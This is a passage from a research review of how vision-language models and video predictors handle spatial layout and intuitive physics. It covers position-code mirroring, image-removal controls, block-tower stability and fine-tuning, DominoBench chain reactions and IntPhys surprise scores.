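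$$w'=W-1-w$$

If a cup is in column 0 of a four-column grid and a plate is in column 3, the encoder now processes the cup as if it were in column 3 and the plate as if it were in column 0. The researchers then compared the model's answer with its answer when they flipped the photograph itself.

The test used 383 left/right questions from CV-Bench. When the position code was altered, the answer to the original photograph matched the answer to the flipped one on 93.2% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. With the position code intact, the answers matched on only 6% to 20% of the questions.

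Reversing the codes is almost the same as moving every patch to the opposite side, so some change in left/right answers was to be expected, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the change is more informative, because the reversal left other possible cues intact, including the way things face within a patch and the order in which patches reach the language model. Those cues evidently had little influence.

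It would be natural to conclude that the models read the order of the two objects from the position code. A control experiment makes this much less certain. Instead of reversing the column numbers, the researchers shifted them by half the width of the grid:

| True column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code after mirroring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Code after a half-grid shift | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

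If a cup is in column 0 and a plate is in column 1, mirroring reverses their order, but the shift keeps the cup to the left of the plate. If answers depended on order, the shift should change the answers only when the objects are on opposite sides of the middle.

Among questions that a model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph, the shift changed 78% to 84% of the answers, almost as many as mirroring did (83% to 95%). If the order explanation were right, the shift would change more answers when it reversed the objects' order, but in InternVL3-2B it changed 83% when it reversed the order and 97% when it kept it.

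This has at least two possible explanations. Mirroring may have disrupted the model, and with only two options, any disruption that changes the answer produces the same answer as a flipped photograph. Mirroring certainly caused some disruption, since it also made two of the models 16 to 18 points worse at counting and left them unable to read single printed words. Alternatively, the model may answer according to which half of the picture the cup is in, regardless of where the plate is. Moving the code for the cup from column 0 to column 2 would then change "left" to "right" even though the plate is still further right.

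Randomly scrambling the columns gives some support to the explanation based on order. Scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than those that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. But scrambles that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of the answers.

The What's Up photographs provide a stricter test because they have four possible answers. Mirroring changed 72% to 95% of the left/right answers to the opposite direction, whereas mere confusion should have spread the changed answers over the other three options. Random scrambles reversed answers much less often in the Qwen models, in most cases no more often than chance would predict, but the half-grid shift reversed them about as often as mirroring did. The position code therefore affects whether the models answer left or right, but the experiments don't establish that the models use it to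 compare the two objects.

The models' mistakes suggest that they sometimes answer without comparing the two objects' positions. Cui and colleagues asked the questions again with the objects swapped, so that "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" became "Is the plate left or right of the cup?", which changes the correct answer. In 64% to 93% of the errors that three models made about left/right and up/down, the model gave the same answer after the swap. A model would do this if it considered only the position of the first object named and both objects were in the same half of the picture. It would also do this if it preferred the word "left", as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did.

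The researchers then tested the position numbers that the language model itself attaches to the patches. Mirroring these changed at most 2.8% of the left/right answers, and reordering the patches also made little difference. This counts against Alam and colleagues' proposal, made for LLaVA, that models lose left/right information when they flatten the grid into a sequence. In these newer models, the encoder seems to add that information to the patch features before the grid is flattened. LLaVA-1.5 may be different. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which shuffling its patches hardly affected accuracy on CV-Bench but greatly reduced it on an artificial test that had no shortcuts.

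### Taking the picture away

Removing a picture is a simple way to test whether an answer depends on it. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, did this with 1,047 questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view. They replaced each photograph with a grey rectangle of the same size and left the question unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the model was using the photograph. If accuracy stays the same, the model was giving whatever answer the words of the question suggest. A model that does worse than chance with the photograph and returns to chance without it is using the photograph but drawing the wrong conclusion.

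All three happened in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every score in the table except the probe's is the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Direction | Probe | Right photograph | Grey rectangle | Wrong photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
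| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The last column shows that an ordinary photograph from another question gave nearly the same results as the grey rectangle. This suggests that the rectangle's results weren't due to the model being confused by an unusual image.

The model clearly used the photograph to answer questions about left and right, but it didn't need the photograph for above and below. The probe was most accurate for above and below, where the answers made no use of the photograph.

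Liao and colleagues describe the habit as a tendency to answer "above", and the model got about 99% of the "above" cases right but only 40% of the "below" cases. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because always answering "above" would score 50% on this measure, not 70%. Without a photograph, only the objects' names could have indicated when to answer "below". The model had probably learned that rugs are usually below tables and lamps above them. A probe could detect the same information in the model's vectors, which would explain the probe's high accuracy.

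An intervention on the model's vectors didn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers amplified the signal for above and below in the middle and later layers, the model's plain accuracy rose from 58.5% to 79%. But the same intervention raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey rectangle, compared with 21 points with the photograph, so nearly all of the improvement was unrelated to what the photograph showed and isn't evidence of hidden spatial knowledge.

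When given the photograph, the model was wrong about "in front" and "behind" more than two-thirds of the time. Liao and colleagues conclude that it detects depth but gets the direction backwards. Yet the same model can evidently judge depth and answer correctly, since it scored 99.5% on "in front of" and "behind" in What's Up, and 72.8% on which object is closer to the camera in another set of photographs.

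The researchers suggest that the dataset and the model follow different conventions, which seems likely. "In front, from the camera's perspective" could mean nearer to the camera or further ahead of it. If the dataset uses one meaning and the model uses the other, the model will score below chance even if it judges depth correctly. Rewording the options as "closer" and "farther" hardly helped, but it wouldn't help if the new options were based on the dataset's reading of the old ones. There were also only 153 depth questions.

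Liao and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen other models. All but the weakest used the photographs to answer questions about left and right. For above and below, the models again relied mostly on habit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.6% on the above-and-below questions, which Liao and colleagues also attribute to habit, because models did about as well with no photograph or the wrong one. If they are right, the object names alone are nearly enough to answer these questions, and a score of 94.6% is almost no evidence about vision.

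### What a spatial test has to rule out

A model can't score well on What's Up by guessing the usual arrangement, because the photographs show the same objects in every arrangement. Gazak and colleagues still suspect that open models pass it partly by relying on object identity and typical scenes. Liao and colleagues' results are evidence against this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model answered 99% of the left/right questions correctly with the correct photograph and 51.5% with the wrong one, so it was using the image. It seems to have a real but limited skill that works for two recognisable objects in different places but fails for two overlapping clouds of dots.

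Other datasets are easier to solve without the images. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, the study of coloured blocks, one model scored 100% on a set of multiple-choice questions with no images, because the correct answer was always the third option. Replacing each image with a grey rectangle would expose this flaw immediately.

A model can write out reasoning for an answer without using the picture. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that when the visual information was missing, reasoning models often made up a justification for one of the options instead of pointing out that it was missing. Step-by-step reasoning also often lowered their spatial scores when the pictures were present.

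Numerical answers need a different check, because a model can reduce its average error without looking at the picture by giving answers close to the average of the true values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average error in estimating the angle of the dots fell from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees after training on rotation, but 44% of its answers were one of three values, all close to the average of the true angles. Gazak and colleagues therefore also measured whether estimates rose and fell with the true angle. On the circular grid, the correlation was 0.69 for people and no higher than 0.47 for any model.

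Probes also need controls, because a probe trained on one picture of a scene may succeed on another picture of it by recognising the scene. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms about machines striking workers on construction sites, avoids this by keeping both pictures of each pair together in either the training data or the test data.

Models can also answer from habit after detecting what is in the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that something familiar had the wrong number of parts, such as an animal with an extra leg. Qwen models sometimes gave the usual number instead of the one shown. In 49.8% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct number a probability above one half, but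 the usual number became dominant in later layers.

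## Block towers: judging whether objects will fall

Predicting what would happen if something in a photograph changed requires knowing where things are and how they affect each other. *The Flip Test* (2026), a study of models that generate video, uses two nearly identical stacks of books, each with another book propped against it. When a hand pulls the prop away, one stack stays standing and the other collapses because it had been leaning on the prop. To predict this, a model has to detect which stack leans and work out what the prop was holding up.

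Captions convey causal knowledge mostly indirectly, by reporting outcomes that somebody noticed. A photograph captioned "The tower fell" shows the rubble but no longer shows the overhang that caused the collapse. A language model can learn from text that unsupported things fall without learning how far a block can overhang before it falls.

### How far a block can overhang

When one solid wooden cube rests on another, gravity acts on the upper cube as if all its weight were at its centre of mass, which is in its middle. The lower cube can push up only where the two touch. If both cubes are 10 centimetres wide and the upper one sits 4 centimetres off-centre, the lower cube can push up directly beneath the upper cube's centre of mass and balance its weight. If the upper cube sits 6 centimetres off-centre, its centre of mass is 1 centimetre past the lower cube's edge, so it tips over.

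With two identical cubes, then, stability depends only on layout: the upper one stays if its offset is less than half a width. A third cube makes it more complicated. Put the middle cube at +4 and the top cube at +8. Each cube's centre still lies above the cube directly below it, but the bottom cube has to support the other two together, and their joint centre of mass is at

$$\bar x=\frac{4m_{\text{middle}}+8m_{\text{top}}}{m_{\text{middle}}+m_{\text{top}}}$$

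If the masses are equal, this is +6, and the upper two cubes fall. If the top cube is hollow and weighs a quarter as much as the middle one, the value is +4.8, and the tower stands. The two towers could look identical in a photograph. If somebody took the top cube away, the middle one would stay put in both cases.

Friction is just as hard to see. Suppose someone pushes sideways at the top edge of a block 20 centimetres tall and 10 wide. The block starts to tip when the push reaches a quarter of its weight, because half the width divided by the height is 0.25. It starts to slide when the push exceeds the friction coefficient times its weight. So the block slides if the coefficient is below 0.25 and tips if it is above.

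Before a model can apply this physics, it has to work out where each block begins and ends, which blocks touch, and how far each block is offset from the one below. It also has to estimate depth, because an offset towards or away from the camera matters as much as a sideways one.

GRIP, a benchmark from *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), tests these steps separately with five questions about each computer-generated picture. For a stack of blocks, the questions are how many blocks there are, whether one block's centre is left or right of another's, which block has the largest offset, whether the stack will tip, and whether it would be stable without its top block. A model that gets the offsets right but misjudges whether the stack will tip probably has a problem with physics rather than layout.

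They publish scores by question only as averages over all 34 of their topics, which include gears, mazes and clocks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 16 models, got 76.6% on the second question, 52.4% on the fourth and 67.3% on the fifth. Always giving the most common answer would score 44.8%, 27.5% and 41.4%, respectively. The "what if" question was not the hardest for this model, even after accounting for how easy each question is to guess. This makes sense for blocks, because removing the top one leaves a simpler stack. Reasoning effort was set to low or switched off in models that had the setting, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

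### What models answered about towers

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on classic psychology experiments. Three were small open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2), and the others were GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. All five are now far out of date, but the experiments are still useful.

The first used 100 photographs of real towers of two to four wooden blocks. Nearly all the models could name the background colour. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 reliably listed the blocks' colours from top to bottom, and only they scored above chance at judging whether the tower was stable. Their margin over chance was small, and Claude 3's could have been luck. The task is hard for people too, as the 107 participants averaged 65.6%, where guessing would give about 50%.

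The second experiment resembled the game Jenga. Each of 42 computer-generated pictures showed a stable pile of 6 to 19 blocks, and the models had to say how many red blocks would fall if the grey one disappeared. GPT-4V and Fuyu came fairly close to people's accuracy and beat a baseline that always answered half the number of blocks. That baseline is weak, though, because if most removals bring down only a few blocks, a model could beat it by always naming a small number.

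Four of the five models gave the same rating for every picture when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible the grey block was for the pile's stability. GPT-4V's ratings varied but were only weakly related to people's ratings. In a third experiment, GPT-4V was shown diagrams of two colliding balls and asked whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there, and it gave the same answer every time.

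These failures don't isolate causal reasoning, because a model must establish what is in the scene before it can predict what removing part of it would do. Even the best model miscounted the blocks in the Jenga pictures by more than one on average, and most models got the direction of the balls wrong although the prompt stated it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a very similar Jenga task in *ViSTR-Bench*. They filmed 117 clips of somebody removing a block from a tower and cut each one before the outcome became obvious. The model had to predict whether the tower would stay up.

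| | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% |
| Always the commonest answer | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |

GPT-5.4 beat the constant answer by three clips. Eleven of the other models scored exactly 35.0%, the score for always giving the rarer answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the video than without it (43.6% from the text alone). People did much better here than on the photographs of wooden towers, probably because a moving tower shows more than a still one. The models had access to the same movement, at least as sampled frames, but evidently made little use of it.

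### Learning by trying

These models answered without special training. Fine-tuning helps a great deal, but only on the task it covers. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL on sets of 10,000 computer-generated pictures. One task was to judge whether a tower would fall. The other was to judge whether any other block in a pyramid would fall if the red one were not there. The larger model, with seven billion parameters, improved from chance to between 61% and 91% on the task it was trained on, depending on the number of blocks. People averaged 63% on the towers and 72% on the pyramids.

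Neither skill carried over to the other task. This is surprising because removing the red block from the smallest pyramid leaves the two-cube problem described above. That pyramid has two blocks at the bottom and one on top, and the red block is always in the bottom row. A model trained on both kinds of picture could do both tasks, so it had enough capacity for both.

Much of developmental psychology suggests a remedy. Piaget and many researchers since have argued that children learn more about how objects behave by handling them than by watching somebody else, because they act on their own predictions and often turn out to be wrong. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar holds for vision-language models. They predicted that a model that learned by acting would transfer its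 skill better than one that learned from correct examples.

The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and pictures of two to four cubes, always from the same camera angle. Every cube was perfectly stacked except one, which was off-centre on top of the tower in one set of pictures and on the floor beside it in the other. There were two tasks for each set. For the off-centre cube, the model had to judge whether the tower was stable and, in a separate task, give a number that would move the cube sideways to the best position. For the cube on the floor, one task asked for the sideways move alone, and the other asked for two numbers to move the cube both sideways and up.

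In supervised fine-tuning, the program showed the model the correct answer for each picture and made that answer more likely. In the acting condition, the model produced 16 answers to each picture, and a reward function scored where each one would put the cube. For a result that stands, the reward is 20·e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the best position. For one that falls it is 2·e^(−d²) − 2, and an unreadable answer gets −5. The training method, GRPO, then compares each reward r with the others for the same picture:

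$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose there were only four answers, with rewards of 20, 7.4, −2 and −2. Their mean is 5.85 and their standard deviation about 9, so the values of A are about 1.6, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes the first two answers more likely, especially the first, and the last two less likely.

The table gives results after 10,000 training steps. Results for learning by acting come before the slash, and those for supervised fine-tuning come after it. The first row shows average scores, where 1 is perfect and an unreadable answer scores −1. The maximum in the other rows is 20.

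| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to move top cube | Trained to move floor cube sideways | Trained to move floor cube sideways and up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Moving top cube | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 0.8 / −0.2 |
| Moving floor cube sideways | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 19.3 |
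| Moving floor cube sideways and up | −0.7 / −0.8 | −0.5 / −0.6 | 3.7 / −5.0 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

With either method, models scored almost perfectly on the task they had trained on, but none could do all four. Moving the top cube and moving the floor cube sideways differ only in how far the cube has to go, yet training on one did not help with the other.

Some of the worst scores reflect the format of the answers. The score of −5.0 comes from a model that had learned to give one number and still did so when the task required two. The score of −0.26 comes from a model that gave unreadable answers to 5,770 of 10,000 questions about stability. Of its remaining answers, 74% were correct.

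Learning by acting did have an advantage in one comparison. After training to move the top cube, the model that had learned by acting judged stability correctly 79% of the time, against 62% for the model trained by supervised fine-tuning. (The 79% comes from the paper's tables; its text gives 62% for both models.) The advantage didn't appear in other models. In a 32-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning transferred somewhat to judging stability, but learning by acting didn't. In the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither method transferred.

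The models also judged the photographs of real wooden towers. Those trained on stability scored 60% when trained by acting and 59% when trained by supervised fine-tuning. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that this is below the human average, which was itself only about 66%. With 100 photographs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the test is too small to show whether these models are closer to people or to guessing.

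### Is this a fair test of learning by acting?

In the acting condition, the model gives one answer, receives a numerical reward, and never sees the tower fall, which is very different from a child playing with bricks. The reward is also highest at the position that supervised fine-tuning gives as the correct answer. Both methods therefore teach the same rule for turning a picture into a number, so their similar results aren't very surprising.

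Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried a longer version, in which the model saw a picture, then two actions and their results, before choosing a final action. The model learned this well, but the skill didn't transfer even to the single-picture version of the same task. The first two actions were supplied, so the model still chose only one of the three itself. Training for up to 48,000 steps and letting the model reason at length didn't help either.

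Other work suggests that learning by acting can work better than imitation when a task has many good answers. In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026), a model that had learned from examples built roughly the right shapes, but with overlapping and weakly connected bricks. After further training with GRPO, 99% of its structures were free of collisions. Imitation penalises a sound structure that differs from the example, whereas a reward for stability doesn't. The tower tasks have a single best position, so this advantage could hardly appear in them. *ICPRL* (2026) describes an agent that improves over repeated attempts at physical puzzles and does well on unfamiliar ones. The agent also has a separately trained model that predicts the results of its actions, so the benefit may not come from acting alone.

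### Missing physics or unused physics?

The models may have failed to transfer because they have no representation of the physics, or because they have one and training connects it to one kind of answer at a time.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained linear probes on 600 pictures of towers with an off-centre top cube. The probes could decode both the cube's offset and the tower's stability throughout the model, even before fine-tuning, and neither training method changed this much. Before fine-tuning, the model's own answers about stability were much less accurate than the probes' predictions. As with the dot patterns, the model contained decodable information that it did not fully use in its answers.

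A further experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B also suggests that models learned something useful for judging stability when they learned to move the top cube. These models got above chance on stability after 5 steps of additional fine-tuning, while the original model took 25 steps to reach chance. Part of their advantage came from knowing how to format an answer, but the original model was still less accurate after 100 steps, when all its answers were readable too. Acting was a worse preparation than supervised fine-tuning here. The models that had started by acting reached 59% to 75%, and those that had started with supervised fine-tuning reached 78% to 84%.

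It is much less clear that the models represent physics. In these pictures every cube except the top one is perfectly stacked, all the cubes are the same size and the camera never moves, so a tower is stable whenever the top cube's offset is less than half a cube's width. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues note that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. A probe may therefore be predicting stability from a distance, which is spatial layout, without using any information about weight or support.

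Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) reports that probes could separate possible from impossible events perfectly in one set of videos, but the language models made poor use of the same features. On a harder set, the probes performed at chance, so the features may not have contained the information the models needed. In *How Far Are Vision-Language Models from Constructing the Real World?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Claude designed house frames. Gemini made fewer support and stability errors than the other two, but about as many geometry errors. A model can therefore be better at working out what supports what without measuring more accurately, although it could have learned such rules from writing about construction.

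Physics training does transfer when the problem is given in words. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), language models trained on simulator-generated questions improved by up to 7 percentage points on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Those problems state the masses and distances, but a model shown a photograph of a tower has to estimate them. The tower experiments don't show whether a model given those values could correctly predict a fall.

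The three-cube tower would make a better test than any of these pictures, because neither the offset of one cube nor a check of each cube against the one below is enough to determine whether it stands. The question could also state that the top cube is hollow, which changes the correct answer without changing the picture. A model that represents support should then change its answer from "falls" to "stands", while one that has only learned a threshold for the offset would probably still answer "falls".

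## Dominoes and impossible events: predicting physical outcomes

Unlike predicting whether a tower stands, predicting a chain reaction involves a series of outcomes, each of which affects what happens next. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 vision-language models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on pictures of chain reactions. When one small measurement decided whether a person lived or died, the best models predicted the outcome correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

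### A seesaw near its tipping point

Each picture shows a side view of a scene on a grid. Somebody pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms, such as ledges, pits, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Each mechanism can kill one person, and the model has to work out who dies.

In one picture, a chain of balls and dominoes ends with a small wooden ball dropping into a bucket on the left arm of a seesaw. Spikes hang from that arm over a person labelled C, and a stone counterweight on the right arm holds them up. The seesaw tips if the ball's turning effect (its mass times its distance from the pivot) is greater than the turning effect that holds the left arm up. The ball has a radius of 0.5 squares and a density of 0.6, and it lands 4.35 squares from the pivot:

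$$0.6\times\pi\times0.5^2\times4.35\approx2.05$$

The empty seesaw's turning effect is about 1.85, so the spikes come down on C. In a second picture, the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide instead of 1.25, which is enough to keep the spikes up. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong, predicting that C would survive in the first and die in the second.

The benchmark has 427 such pairs. The two pictures differ in one measurement, by one to three grid steps, and only one person's fate changes. A model that gives the same answer for both is right about that person exactly half the time. Recognising objects doesn't help, because both pictures contain the same ones. The correct answers come from a physics simulator, and Ferrara kept a pair only if small changes in friction and bounciness didn't change anyone's fate. He also removed 73 of the original 500 pairs because someone in them died without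 being visibly touched by anything.

The table gives percentages without help and then with a hint that writes out the deciding calculation.

| Model | Right about the deciding person | Right about everyone in both pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 → 81 | 40 → 42 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75 → 80 | 39 → 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 → 85 | 16 → 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 → 88 | 13 → 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (open) | 53 → 78 | 5 → 22 |
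| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 47 → 54 | 4 → 8 |

On a subset of 124 pictures, Gemini 4 Argon was right about the deciding person 71% of the time without help, and Claude Fable 5.2 69% of the time. The four Claude models that answered the full set gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half of the pairs. They seem to have predicted a typical chain reaction without checking whether the changed measurement mattered.

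### Misread pictures or missing calculations

To test whether the models were misreading the layout, Ferrara replaced the pictures with text giving exact coordinates. Three Claude models were right about the deciding person 60% to 64% of the time with the text, compared with 57% to 59% with the pictures. A hint pointing to the deciding step raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 58% to 73%, but raised the other two models' accuracy by no more than 6 points. Writing out the calculation raised all three to between 82% and 91%.

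Ferrara concludes that most errors come from the calculation rather than from reading the picture. This seems right for the Claude models, but the last hint gives both a formula and the numbers to put into it. Some of those numbers, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge, can't be read from a still picture. A hint that gave only the formula would show whether the models could find the numbers themselves.

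The dominoes avoid this problem because their outcome doesn't depend on speed. Under Ferrara's simplified rule, a domino knocks over the next one if the gap between them is shorter than the domino is tall. Both lengths are visible on the grid. Even so, the seven commercial models that answered the full set were right only 49% to 55% of the time when a row of dominoes decided the outcome, so unknown speeds can't explain all the failures. When given the rule and the numbers, the models scored between 60% and 95%.

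Ferrara also says that the strongest models don't work out on their own the quantity that decides the outcome. This claim is too broad, because the two GPT-6 models are exceptions. Without hints, they were right 91% to 93% of the time about whether a jumper would clear a wall and whether a notched ball would miss a person's head, which it does only if the notch faces down as the ball passes. They couldn't have scored that well just by recognising the objects. The hint lowered their scores on jumps to 72% and 74%, even though the calculation in it gives the correct answer for every picture.

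Ferrara reports accuracy by mechanism rather than by the length of the chain, but there is indirect evidence that errors build up along the chain. With the deciding calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the deciding person in 85% of pictures and about everyone in 62%. So in 23% of pictures, it got the hardest step right but made a mistake about somebody else.

*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of a sequence directly. Models were given the start of a real video and had to put shuffled later frames in order. GPT-5.5 was right 72% of the time with three frames and 40.5% with four, while chance falls from 16.7% to 4.2%. Some of this drop is expected because a longer sequence gives more opportunities for error. Three frames contain three pairs to put in order and four contain six, so if a model judged each pair independently, a score of 72% would fall to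 about 0.72², or 52%. Three of the four best models scored below their own estimates calculated this way, but the fourth, ByteDance's Seed 1.8, scored above its estimate, falling only from 61% to 46.5%.

### Possible and impossible clips

Developmental psychologists have a way to test physical expectations without requiring a prediction in words. They show infants possible and impossible events and measure how long the infants look at each. Researchers have adapted these violation-of-expectation tests for models that process video.

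*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic computer-generated clips covering four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path and either changes direction or continues straight ahead, with or without a brick obstacle in the way. The ball has to change direction if the obstacle is there and continue straight if it isn't. Because each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model can't succeed by associating one movement with impossibility.

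People rated the plausibility of one clip at a time, and the researchers took the majority verdict of three people. Vision-language models were also shown one clip at a time and asked whether its events were plausible.

The researchers scored video predictors differently. V-JEPA, from Meta, learns from video without captions by predicting the features of hidden parts from the visible parts. For a test clip x, the encoder converts the context frames into features f_C(x) and later frames into target features f_T(x). A predictor p estimates the targets from the context, and the "surprise" score is the distance d between the estimate and the targets:

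$$S(x)=d\big(p(f_C(x)),\,f_T(x)\big)$$

V-JEPA gets a pair right if S is higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The last column is for the original IntPhys, an older test with simpler scenes.

| | Judged | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Single clips | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
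| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single clips | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | Single clips | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| V-JEPA | Pairs | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Pairs | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pairs | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |

V-JEPA's lead over Gemini on the original test, 98.3% to 56.4%, doesn't establish that captions were the problem. VideoMAEv2 also learned from video without captions, by reconstructing hidden pixels, and scored only 59.4%, so leaving out captions isn't enough for a high score. The models also learned from different data, and comparing two clips is easier than judging one. The predictors' accuracy was closer to chance when Bordes and colleagues had them judge single clips from IntPhys 2. A fair test of captions would need matched training on the same videos, like the comparison of CLIP and DINO on still images.

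On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2's advantage over the vision-language models almost disappears. The main-set scores are slightly inflated because each is the model's best from about a dozen runs with different settings. The held-out scores come from one run, but that set contains only 172 pairs, so chance alone typically shifts a pair score by almost four points. All the models in the table date from mid-2025 or earlier.

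Predictors' scores may depend heavily on the choice of settings. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed procedure on 2,048 pairs from *GRASP* (2023), a test of eight physical concepts including gravity, support and inertia. The original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. Further training on video raised this to 55.6%, and a version that also learned from physical time series scored 57.8%.

### What the surprise score measures

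A model that has learned a physical rule should make a large prediction error when an impossible event breaks that rule. But a possible event can also produce a large error if it is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated these two causes of error with animations of a falling sphere. The sphere falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the height of the platform or continues below it. The table shows how V-JEPA 2's average error changed.

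| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything could have stopped it. Perhaps the model had mainly learned that moving things keep moving. If the experiment had tested only the opening, the result would have looked like an understanding of support. The experiment used one kind of scene, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge in general, but it does show how a result that looks like physical understanding can come from a simpler regularity.

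Hristov and colleagues also looked for information about plausibility inside the encoder. They trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's features for IntPhys 2 clips and tested them on unseen scenes. The probes distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% for simple statistics about colour and motion. V-JEPA 2's features therefore contain some relevant information, but not much that a linear probe can use. The encoder's middle layers may be a better place to look than its output, since *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that their features were the most useful for detecting violations. This resembles the depth results for Perception Encoder.

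If a model detects a violation, its error should rise when and where the violation becomes visible. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the average error over the whole predicted video with the error in the affected region. For a small V-JEPA trained on recordings from infants' head-mounted cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The whole-video measure was correct on 66 pairs, but the local measure was wrong on 19 of those.

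That model was early in training and scored below 50% on both measures, so some of the disagreement could be noise. On clips that test whether objects move continuously, the score of a larger model, a V-JEPA trained on two million videos, rose from about 68% to 73% when Xu and Cai counted only the affected region. But the score of a small model trained on another set of infants' recordings fell from about 80% to 54%, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from other parts of the picture.

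Some video predictors also take an action as input, which allows a more direct test of cause and effect. Hristov and colleagues kept the outcome the same and gave three such models the wrong action. The prediction error rose in all three, so their predictions depended on the action. Changing an object's colour also raised the error, so a high error doesn't necessarily mean the model has detected a wrong cause.

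### From the encoder to the answer

Vision-language models could lose information about an impossible event at several points. *Pixels to Principles* looked for that information in nine models from three families (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision), using GRASP's 4,096 clips. Half of the clips show plausible events and half show implausible ones, such as a dropped ball that stops in mid-air.

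On average, the models scored close to chance. The largest versions of Qwen and InternVL scored just over 53%, compared with about 80% for people. But accuracy varied widely between scenes, and the largest InternVL scored 97.7% on one scene about gravity and support.

Some models had trouble with much simpler questions, such as which way a ball was rolling. On that question, the largest InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision models scored between 24% and 46%, depending on how the researchers obtained the answer, where chance is 25%. A model that can't report a ball's direction is unlikely to judge correctly whether its path is possible. The largest Qwen model reported the direction with 99.4% accuracy under the best method, and averaged 99.7% across questions about colour, direction, movement and shape. It still scored near chance on plausibility, so a failure to report these basic properties can't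 explain that result.

The researchers then trained small neural networks as probes at four points:

| Where the probe looked | What it found about plausibility on GRASP |
| --- | --- |
| Encoder output | 85.0% for the largest InternVL, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, 70.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen |
| After the projection layer | Usually lower, but higher in two of the InternVL models |
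| Language model's last layer, short question | Above chance |
| Language model's last layer, question with physical rules | Above chance, but lower than at the encoder in all nine models |

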